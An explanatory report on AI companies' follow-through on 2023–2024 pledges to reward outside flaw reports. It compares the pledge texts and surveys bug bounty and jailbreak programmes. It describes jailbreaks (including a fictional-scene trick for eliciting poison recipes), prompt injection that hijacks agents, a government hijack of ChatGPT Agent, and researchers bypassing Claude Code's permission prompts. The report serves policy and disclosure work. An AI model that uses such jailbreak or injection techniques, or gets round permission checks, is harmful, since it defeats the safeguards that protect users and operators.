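# How AI companies followed through on their 2023–2024 pledges to encourage outside reporting of flaws

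## What the companies promised, and in what words

Third-party reporting means that people outside a company find problems in its AI systems and tell the company. They may be academics, professional security testers, hobbyists or ordinary users. Software companies have long welcomed such reports and often pay for them. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would reward such reports too. The G7 governments put similar words into a code of conduct for AI developers that October, and sixteen companies repeated the promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In this report, "the reporting pledge" means any of these three versions of the promise.

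Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called on AI developers to invest in support for independent researchers who look for flaws. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, said this was needed because companies were deploying AI systems to hundreds of millions of people while their means of finding and fixing flaws lagged far behind those of software security.

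Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published statement of how to report a problem and what to expect afterwards. It may or may not offer payment. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. Both have a scope, which is the list of systems and kinds of problem that the company accepts reports about. Security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately, allow a limited time for a fix, and then publish.

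A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone reach data, accounts or systems they should not. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers could, under certain conditions, take remote control within a session and impersonate the user, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

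A model flaw is a problem in how a model behaves, such as unsafe, biased or false output. It can occur without anyone breaking into the system. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes the example of a healthcare chatbot that harms patients by giving wrong information.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may give the recipe if a user asks for a novel scene in which a chemist explains it. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Jailbreaks remain common. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

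Prompt injection is harder to classify. Someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the instructions make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. The weakness is in the model's behaviour, but the result can be stolen data, which is a security team's concern. The wording of the pledge a company signed determined whether it had promised to reward reports of any of these problems.

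### The White House commitment and its two routes

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the fourth is headed "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". In the first of its two sentences, the companies recognise that AI systems may still have weaknesses after robust red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. In the second, they commit either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or to "include AI systems ...".

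The "or" gives companies two ways to keep the promise. A company that takes the first must reward reports of at least some model flaws, because unsafe behaviour is the only example in the sentence. The second doesn't specify any kind of flaw, so a company whose bug bounty paid only for security vulnerabilities could add its chatbot's website and servers to the eligible systems and go on paying only for break-ins. That would satisfy the letter of the promise, even though someone who found a reliable way to get poison recipes out of the chatbot could not claim a reward.

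The commitment as a whole, however, is more naturally read as offering the second route for the convenience of companies that already ran a bounty and saw no point in building another. Its heading covers "issues" as well as vulnerabilities, and it starts from the idea that red-teaming misses things, which is a worry about how models behave at least as much as about servers. But the sentence does not require that reading, and outside reviewers later had to decide for themselves whether a narrow bounty complies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitment into two yes-or-no tests, one for each route, although a company needed to pass only one to keep its word.

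Even the first route requires little, since a company could hold one contest, pay the winner and close it. The commitment sets no minimum reward and does not require companies to fix what outsiders find. However, an unpaid vulnerability disclosure policy satisfies neither route, because it offers no bounty, contest or prize.

The White House gave the press a looser version on the same day. Its fact sheet is archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In it, the companies commit to "facilitating" the discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities, because a robust reporting mechanism allows people to find and fix them quickly. A company could meet that wording with a well-run inbox, without paying anyone for reports. The fact sheet also omits the full text's reference to unsafe behaviours. Readers of the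 two White House documents could therefore reach different conclusions about what the companies owed.

*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is a line-by-line commentary on the fact sheet from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Michael Depp called the reporting pledge "generally a great idea" but saw a difficulty with models that anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can act on a report and protect every user at once. With a downloadable model, such as Meta's newly released Llama 2, each user would have to patch their own copy, so a badly handled report might mainly inform attackers. The fourth commitment has no separate provision for downloadable models.

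### Which models the promise covered

The White House text also limits which models the commitments cover. In the July version, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The frontier here means the models then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2.

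The companies promised bounties "for systems within scope", which meant models more powerful than any already released. Read strictly, the promise of a new bounty covered no AI product that the public could use when the companies signed on 21 July 2023. Only an unreleased model could have qualified, and outsiders have no ordinary way to test one. Tim Fist, another CNAS commentator, drew much the same conclusion at the time. He read the commitments as excluding any system no more capable than GPT-4 and, apparently, narrow-purpose systems too.

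The second route may not be limited in this way. The words "for systems within scope" appear next to the bounties, contests and prizes, while the second route is to add "AI systems" to an existing programme. The scope clause also begins with a condition about commitments that mention particular models, and the fourth commitment mentions none. One could therefore argue that a company taking the second route had to add GPT-4 or Claude 2 from the first day. But a company could choose the first route instead and wait for its next model.

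How long a company could wait before owing a bounty depends on the word "current". If it means July 2023, the pledge covered any later model that beat GPT-4, which within a few years included almost every flagship. If it means the time of each new release, the pledge covers a model only when it beats everything rivals have released, and a company whose models never do so would never owe a bounty. The list of named models suggests the first reading. Neither version of the clause contains a test for "overall more powerful", which makes it hard to apply when one model is better at code and another at images.

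On 12 September 2023 eight more companies signed, and the White House changed the clause that sets which models the commitments cover. In the second-round text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the fourth commitment is word for word the same, but the commitments now apply to models that surpass the signing company's own "current most advanced model". The strict reading again excludes every product on sale that day, because no company's released model is stronger than that company's best. The change affected which later models would be covered. Cohere, a smaller developer in the second round, would have had to surpass GPT-4 before the July clause covered one of its models, whereas the September clause required it only to surpass its own best model.

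That makes the later wording more sensible for a mixed group of companies, though it has its own gap. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, and the clause never applies to a company that trains nothing stronger than what it already has. The September text also has a new opening sentence, under which companies' responsibilities differ according to their role in building and supplying AI. This gives a signatory more room to argue that a commitment fits other companies better.

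It is unclear from the two texts whether the first seven companies moved to the September clause or stayed with the July one. Wang and colleagues describe the change as a modification of the commitments' scope, and they judged every company on the same basis, its flagship model at the end of 2024.

### The British request for working channels

Between the two White House rounds and the Seoul summit, the British government produced the most specific wording of the period as it prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading companies in September to set out their safety policies, and they published them on 27 October. The press release lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and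 OpenAI. The UK government's page of company policies (2023) adds a seventh, Inflection, and so includes all the first White House signatories. It also lists the nine subjects on which the government had asked for policies, including a "reporting structure for vulnerabilities" through which outsiders could identify safety and security issues.

The longer paper that the UK government published alongside the answers recommends that companies establish "clear, user-friendly, and publicly described processes for receiving model vulnerability reports". It adds that these processes must be publicly accessible and "function effectively". The American text has no equivalent of that last requirement, so a company that announced a bounty but left the reports unread would meet the White House wording but not the British.

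The paper also settles, at least on paper, what kinds of problem a reporting process could take in. Its authors use "vulnerability" for any unidentified safety or security issue, which is much wider than a security vulnerability, and they list eight classes:

- jailbreaks
- prompt injection
- privacy attacks, which extract information that should stay private, such as other users' conversations
- misuse opportunities that the company has not yet addressed
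- controllability issues, when a model acts in ways that diverge substantially from what its users intend
- poisoning attacks, in which someone manipulates training data to make the model worse
- bias and discrimination
- performance issues, such as the healthcare chatbot's wrong answers

Perhaps three of these are ordinary work for security teams. The rest are mostly model flaws, which the British list includes by name, while the White House text has only the phrase about unsafe behaviours.

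The same paper argues that companies could not simply apply the bug bounty, the White House's chosen instrument, to models, for two reasons. With ordinary software, an engineer who understands a bug can usually correct the code, but it can be unclear how to fix a model vulnerability even after someone has found it. A bounty also needs rules about what counts as a valid report, which are especially hard to write in advance for a model. The first difficulty also weakens the case for coordinated disclosure. The threat of publication after a delay gives a company a reason to hurry, but if no fix exists when the delay ends, publication may mainly help attackers. The paper therefore recommends that companies decide and publicly describe which kinds of findings they will share and with whom, and that they publish general lessons from their reporting programmes.

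The paper's security chapter also recommends ways for security researchers to report vulnerabilities "and receive legal safe harbour for doing so". A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith. The White House commitments, the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul text contain no such promise.

The British government's paper was precise but imposed no obligations. The government described it as a "potential menu" and denied that it was policy companies must enact. Each company answered the request in its own words. Although nobody signed the British wording, it gives a clear contemporary account of what a good reporting channel would look like.

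### Hiroshima and Seoul

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* came out of a process that Japan led as G7 chair in 2023. Third-party reporting falls under Action 2, which concerns vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment. The code lists the same bounties, contests and prizes as the White House text, in almost the same words, but its request is far weaker. Organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example," facilitating such reporting, so one that considers a bounty and decides against it has done what the G7 encouraged. The code also omits the White House text's mention of unsafe behaviours and its phrase about adding AI systems to existing bug bounties.

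The G7 Code asks for less commitment than the White House text, but it covers more systems and seeks reports from a wider public. It covers reporting by users as well as by third parties, and encourages organisations to keep appropriate records of reported incidents. It also states that reporting mechanisms should, where appropriate, be "accessible to a diverse set of stakeholders". An invitation-only bounty for professional hackers would therefore fit the Code poorly, although it would easily fit the White House text. The Code also lacks the White House scope clause. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems", without a test for which systems qualify, and because Action 2 is about systems already in use, it must include products on the market.

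The G7 used firmer language about security. Under Action 6, on security controls, organisations should have safeguards that include "a commitment to have in place a vulnerability management process". But Action 6 does not mention outsiders, so a company could limit the process to its own staff.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, reduced the promise to one clause. They dealt mainly with severe risk. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France, setting out which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do about them. The clause on outside reporting is in a long sentence before the numbered commitments, where the companies affirm that they will implement "current best practices", including "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety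 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text.

The Seoul clause is the heading of the fourth White House commitment with "incent" changed to "incentivize". The other seven best practices in the sentence follow the other White House headings in the same order. The drafters left out everything under the heading, including the bounties, the unsafe behaviours and the "or". This made little difference to companies that had already signed in Washington, since the fuller text still applied to them. Companies that signed only at Seoul, such as Mistral and Samsung, promised an incentive without specifying what it would be, so thanks in a blog post might count, or what kind of reports would earn it.

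The Seoul commitments improved on the White House scope clause by defining frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The word "match" meant that the commitments covered the best models on the market in May 2024 from the day of signing, which the White House wording had not done. But a signatory whose models trailed the leaders could still say that none of them was frontier AI.

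The position of the clause also weakened it. The companies promised public transparency about how they carried out the numbered commitments I to VI, but the sentence on best practices has no number, so that promise does not cover it. The deadline applies only to the safety frameworks, so a signatory could write nothing about third-party reporting without missing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such frameworks by December 2025.

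| Text | Verb | Object | Means | Models covered | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "commit to" | Weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors"; no kind named for the second route | Bounties, contests or prizes, or an existing bug bounty | Stronger than the industry frontier | None |
| White House, September 2023 | As in July | As in July | As in July | Stronger than the company's own best | None |
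| UK paper, October 2023 | "establish", as a suggestion | Any class of model vulnerability, including bias and poor performance | Public, user-friendly process that works | Equal to or above the most advanced | None |
| Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | "encouraged to consider" | Issues and vulnerabilities after deployment | Bounties, contests or prizes, as examples | "Most advanced", with no test | None |
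| Seoul, May 2024 | "incentivize" | Issues and vulnerabilities | None named | Equal to or above the most advanced | None |

### Who signed, and for how long

Companies joined the White House commitments in three rounds and the Seoul commitments in two. The G7 left the Hiroshima Code open for any organisation to endorse, including universities and public bodies, so it has no signatories in the same sense.

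| Text | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
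| Seoul | Added by 7 February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the second round of White House signatories, and its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) adds Apple. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gives the original Seoul list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four late additions from an update to the British government's page. Of the 26 signatories, ten are on both lists, six signed only the White House commitments and ten signed only the Seoul commitments. The ten that signed only at Seoul include the Chinese developers and xAI, and their whole pledge on outside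 reporting is the single clause.

The companies intended the White House commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration called them a "bridge to government action". Its officials expected law to follow, which may explain some of the loose drafting. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, wondered from the start whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation, and how much force they would have without legislation.

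Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the companies' commitments. President Trump signed a new order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, the order is explicitly voluntary, disclaims any mandatory licensing, and does not settle how vulnerabilities found by AI systems will reach the people who must defend against them. The order does not look like regulation covering the same ground as the pledge, so signatories have no good reason to treat the pledge as expired. The companies never specified whose regulations would end the pledge, or who would decide when that had happened.

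None of the texts set a format for reports, a deadline for answering them, or a body to check that the channels existed and worked. The British paper came closest with its demand that processes function effectively, but it set no deadline. The G7 did promise to develop monitoring tools, which led to the voluntary questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025. The White House commitments had nothing comparable. In July 2023, Fist had asked for a way for companies to prove that they had met particular commitments. Two years later, Wang and colleagues were still recommending a modest version, in which each company could publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each promise.

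## The reporting programmes companies opened

Some companies were already paying outsiders for security reports when they signed the pledge. Engadget, in its coverage of OpenAI's first bug bounty, noted that Google had paid $6.5 million in 2019. Apple was offering up to $2 million for ways around Lockdown Mode, a setting that hardens its devices against targeted attacks. These companies could take the second White House route by adding their AI systems to an existing bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic also built separate programmes for model flaws, with different rules for who may join and what they can earn.

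### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, just over three months before the White House signing. Anyone could take part through Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounties for others. Rewards ran from $200 for a minor finding to $20,000 for an exceptional one, though most reports would earn far less than that. TechTarget gave the range for an individual flaw as $200 to $6,500.

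The bounty covered faults in OpenAI's software and excluded reports about what its models said. Someone who got ChatGPT to explain how to do something harmful had to report it through a separate, unpaid form, which OpenAI's researchers used to improve the model. The month before the bounty opened, ChatGPT had gone offline after users reported seeing the titles of other people's conversations. The bounty was well suited to privacy failures like this one, which security teams know how to trace and repair.

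OpenAI therefore already had a bounty when it signed, and could claim to have taken the second route without changing anything. A year later the bounty still excluded problems with the models themselves, and Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* counted this against the company.

In *Security on the Path to AGI*, published on 26 March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for security reports from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. It raised its ordinary rewards in November 2026. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex or in the interface that developers use to build on its models.

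The $172,000 in the headline includes bonuses, and OpenAI's base reward for an exceptional finding is still capped at $100,000. The company pays more for high-quality reports, such as those with a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the bug. A five-tier loyalty scheme adds bonuses that are larger at the higher tiers, and short campaigns have separate bonus pools for people who test newly launched features. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting an award and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days.

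### OpenAI's programmes for model flaws

By 2025 OpenAI was also paying for reports of one kind of model flaw, universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information. It ran private bounty campaigns for these jailbreaks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

For the GPT-5 round, OpenAI (2025) took applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025 and started testing the next day. Entrants had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, each in a fresh conversation, without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. It invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers and considered new applicants.

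OpenAI's next round, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), was open for applications from 23 April to 22 June. It set five questions instead of ten and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, so a prompt that worked only in ChatGPT would not have qualified. OpenAI again offered the $25,000 for the first complete success. A second entrant who found a different universal jailbreak had no guaranteed reward, even though OpenAI would have had another flaw to fix.

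On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, and the programme now covers GPT-5.6 and later models as OpenAI adds them. Applications are now open all year instead of in rounds. Applicants must still give their name, affiliation and experience, be accepted, and sign a confidentiality agreement before they can test for a reward.

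OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities but could still cause real harm. Like the company's security bounty, it runs on Bugcrowd, and OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports between the two programmes.

Most of the OpenAI programme's scope concerns agents, such as ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI accepts prompt injections that hijack someone's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the person's private information. The attack must work at least half the time. This threshold filters out flukes, but it also excludes an injection that works four times in ten, which would still be useful to a criminal who could plant it on a busy website. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents taking prohibited actions at scale on OpenAI's website, and of other harmful actions if the reporter can show plausible and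 material harm.

Two further categories protect the company at least as much as its users. One covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals confidential details about the model's reasoning. The other covers ways to bypass account controls, such as evading a ban or getting past checks against automated use.

OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks and directs people interested in them to the company's private campaigns. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear, specific fix, but it decides those case by case. A healthcare chatbot's wrong answer, the British government's example of a model flaw, could hurt someone. To be paid for reporting it, a finder would need OpenAI to agree that a discrete step could fix it, which is hard to show when the error is spread through the model's training.

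The rewards are modest compared with OpenAI's other bounties. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top payment as $7,500, for a severe problem that the researcher can reproduce consistently and reports with clear recommended steps or mitigations. A critical security vulnerability in ChatGPT can earn four times as much, before any bonus. Some model flaws also earn more. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, but only to people it has admitted in advance.

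### Anthropic's invitation-only bounties

Anthropic began with an invitation-only programme that paid people for reporting safety problems in its released models. The company ran it with HackerOne, another firm that manages bounties. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which Anthropic posted in August 2024, mentions this earlier programme but does not give its start date, so it is unclear whether the programme came before the pledge.

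Anthropic added a reward of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. People could apply until 16 August, and the company planned to contact those it chose in the autumn.

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported on 8 August that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of its earlier bounty, unless Axios did not count an invitation-only scheme as formal. Either way, paying for model flaws was still unusual enough to be reported as news a year after the White House signing.

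Anthropic asked the chosen researchers to attack a safety system it had not yet released. This can catch problems before they reach the public, but it is closer to hiring temporary testers than to taking reports from people who find flaws in products they use. Anthropic asked anyone who found a safety problem in its current models to email the details, but offered no reward for these reports. It said it planned to open the bounty more widely later.

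Such a bounty can attract considerable work. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check for dangerous content according to written principles. The prototype guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and participants had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, an average of about sixteen hours each.

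Anthropic ran another round in May 2025 to test an updated version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The top reward rose to $25,000. This round covered only jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the 2024 bounty had also covered cybersecurity. Researchers from the previous year took part, and new ones could apply. The round ended on 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved its participants to a new invitation-only bounty on Claude Opus 4.

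Anthropic also announced in that day's update that it was accepting reports of universal jailbreaks people had seen on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. This is useful because someone who notices a dangerous jailbreak may not want to become a professional tester, and the company needs to know about it just as much.

The closed bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks was still running in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Both have a professional interest in the subject. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release. They describe similar arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement before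 submitting anything.

### Anthropic's open programmes

Anthropic also had a public vulnerability disclosure policy, which offered no payment. It covered technical weaknesses in the company's websites and applications, and excluded adversarial testing of models and problems with their responses. On 7 May 2026 the company closed the policy to new reports and sent people to a public bug bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026).

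The move brought money to security researchers but changed little for people who report model flaws. Anthropic's bounty policy limits rewards to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). People who find these can email the same address that the old policy gave, with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem.

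Anyone can join Anthropic's bounty unless they are under US sanctions or live in a sanctioned country. The policy sets no maximum payment. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a change to the documentation describing a security risk. When several people report the same bug, Anthropic pays only the first, provided it can reproduce the bug from their report. Every submission needs a working demonstration, and Anthropic may close reports written by AI or produced by automated scanners if they are false or theoretical.

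Some of the rules reflect problems with Anthropic's newer products. Claude Code, its coding tool, asks the user's permission before running certain commands, and researchers had evidently found many ways around the prompt. Anthropic was working on a broader fix when it published the policy. It still welcomed reports of these bypasses but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix would cover them. The policy also treats products in preview or beta as less central for their first month, which is when outsiders can first test them.

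Anthropic's third programme accepts jailbreaks from anyone but pays nothing. It covers Claude Fable 5. The US government reportedly suspended public access to this model within days of its launch because of its hacking abilities. Quartz (2026) reported the planned programme around 1 July 2026, when the restrictions ended. Anthropic then opened it on HackerOne for "potential cyber jailbreaks" and published a draft scale for rating their severity. The programme excludes ways of getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, because Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts.

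Barton-Cooper and Gleave find this programme much better than the closed bounties in one way, because researchers can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They think the difference is due to outside pressure on Anthropic, which had to show the government that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks. The timing supports this explanation, but there may also be a practical reason to treat the subjects differently. Hackers and defenders have long shared technical details of software weaknesses, while there is no comparable tradition of publishing instructions for biological weapons.

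The lack of payment is odd because in 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that unlocked dangerous help with hacking. The Fable 5 programme pays nothing for one, although the model is far more capable and people are using it.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google and Microsoft took the second White House route about three months after signing the pledge. In October 2023, Google extended its existing bug bounty to generative AI, and it later opened a separate AI reward programme. Microsoft launched a bounty for the AI features of its Bing search engine the same month, and later turned it into one for its Copilot assistant. Both companies could fairly present their October moves as keeping their pledge.

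Neither extension covered jailbreaks by the following summer, when Transformer reported that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded them, along with cases where someone got a model to help with misuse. It quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies' safety work for the project AI Lab Watch. He thought the commitment was so vague that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

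In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google and Meta still excluded jailbreaks and problems with model content from their reporting programmes. The companies' programmes concentrated on familiar security problems, such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts. Google has explained why it prefers to handle bad output through the feedback tools in its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", or mark it as a harmful action. Google sends no acknowledgement, and the user cannot find out whether anyone acted on the report. A separate form for reporting unlawful content carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to explain the method behind a jailbreak, so a researcher can flag one bad answer but can't easily tell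 Google how to produce others like it. The tools may well serve ordinary users who want to complain about a response, but they offer no reward and so do little to fulfil a promise to provide incentives.

SecurityWeek reported that Google paid $17 million in bounties across all its programmes in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2019 figure, so money does not seem to be the obstacle there.

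### SpaceXAI, Apple and the remaining signatories

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, signed only the Seoul pledge. Its bug bounty excludes model issues and directs people to report them to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The message included screenshots of several seriously harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

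This is one researcher's experience with one report, and staff may have acted on it without replying. Still, if a detailed warning about chemical weapons gets no human answer, people with less alarming findings have little reason to report them. The address also falls short of the Seoul wording, because it offers no payment for reports and so gives nobody an incentive to look for flaws.

In 2023, Apple was already offering $2 million for defeating the protections on its devices, which shows how much a company will pay for a security vulnerability it fears. Someone who found Apple's AI features giving dangerous answers would not qualify for that reward.

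The table below leaves out Amazon, Adobe, Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, and the other companies that signed only at Seoul, including Mistral, Samsung, Naver and Zhipu. Their programmes have not been checked, and some of these companies may well run bounties that cover AI. A dash marks a detail that has not been checked.

### What was new, and what earns a reward

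| Company and programme | Start | Accepts | Top payment | Who may join | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | April 2023 | Security vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology bounties | By August 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public programme | July 2026 |
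| Anthropic, safeguard bounties | August 2024, after an undated earlier bounty | Universal jailbreaks, since 2025 on weapons | $25,000 in May 2025 | Accepted applicants | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, public bounty | By May 2026 | Security vulnerabilities | None stated | Anyone not under sanctions | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, Cyber Jailbreak programme | July 2026 | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Unpaid | Anyone | August 2026 |
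| Google, bug bounty | By 2019; generative AI added October 2023 | Security vulnerabilities; no jailbreaks | – | – | August 2026 |
| Microsoft, Bing then Copilot bounty | October 2023 | No jailbreaks in 2024 | – | – | Mid-2024 |
| Meta, bug bounty | By mid-2024 | Security vulnerabilities; no jailbreaks | – | – | August 2026 |
| SpaceXAI, bug bounty | By August 2026 | Security vulnerabilities; no model issues | – | – | August 2026 |
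| Apple, bug bounty | By April 2023 | Security vulnerabilities | $2 million in 2023 | – | April 2023 |

Several of the companies' security bounties are older than the pledge, but much of what they built for AI is newer. Google and Microsoft added AI products to their bounty programmes about three months after signing. Programmes for model flaws took longer. Anthropic opened its universal jailbreak bounty after a year, and OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty after more than two and a half years. Anthropic's first bounty for model flaws is undated, and it is the only one that might have opened before the signing.

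How many of these programmes exist because of the pledge is unclear. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic announcements, only Anthropic's August 2024 post mentions it, and there the company wrote only that the bounty "aligns with" the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code. Both companies also had their own reasons to want the help. Anthropic used its bounties to test filters it needed before releasing stronger models, and the Fable 5 programme followed a confrontation with the government. The pledge may have made such programmes easier to justify inside a company, but the companies might have opened most of them anyway.

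Three of the eleven programmes clearly pay for model flaws: OpenAI's biology bounty, its Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's safeguard bounty. The Safety Bug Bounty comes closest to covering both model flaws and conventional security flaws, because it accepts reports of prompt injections that steal data, but OpenAI sends ordinary cases of unauthorised access to its security bounty. Google, Microsoft and Meta may also pay for some prompt injections, since a company can refuse jailbreaks and still accept prompt injections, as OpenAI does.

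Anyone who finds a way into other people's ChatGPT accounts can report it today and may earn tens of thousands of dollars, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons must first apply to OpenAI or Anthropic and be accepted. None of the three programmes lists a reward for finding that a model is biased or gives false medical advice, although either problem could affect far more people than a jailbreak that only a skilled tester can find.

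## Which kinds of flaw the programmes accept

Most AI companies never signed the pledge, and most have published no policy on whether they accept reports of flaws in their AI. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and recorded which flaws people could report under each one.

### How the Edinburgh researchers read the policies

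The researchers took their vendors from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories of AI. These included model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They excluded companies that had only installed a chatbot on their websites. To find each vendor's policy, they searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, a standard way for websites to publish their security contacts. Then they checked the vendor's own site.

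Ninety-six vendors, or 36%, had no identifiable channel for reporting flaws. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had an unpaid vulnerability disclosure policy. The remaining 21 vendors gave only an email address or similar contact.

The researchers then searched for AI terms in the 168 policies they had found. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 short units and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of them independently sorted the same 100 units. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

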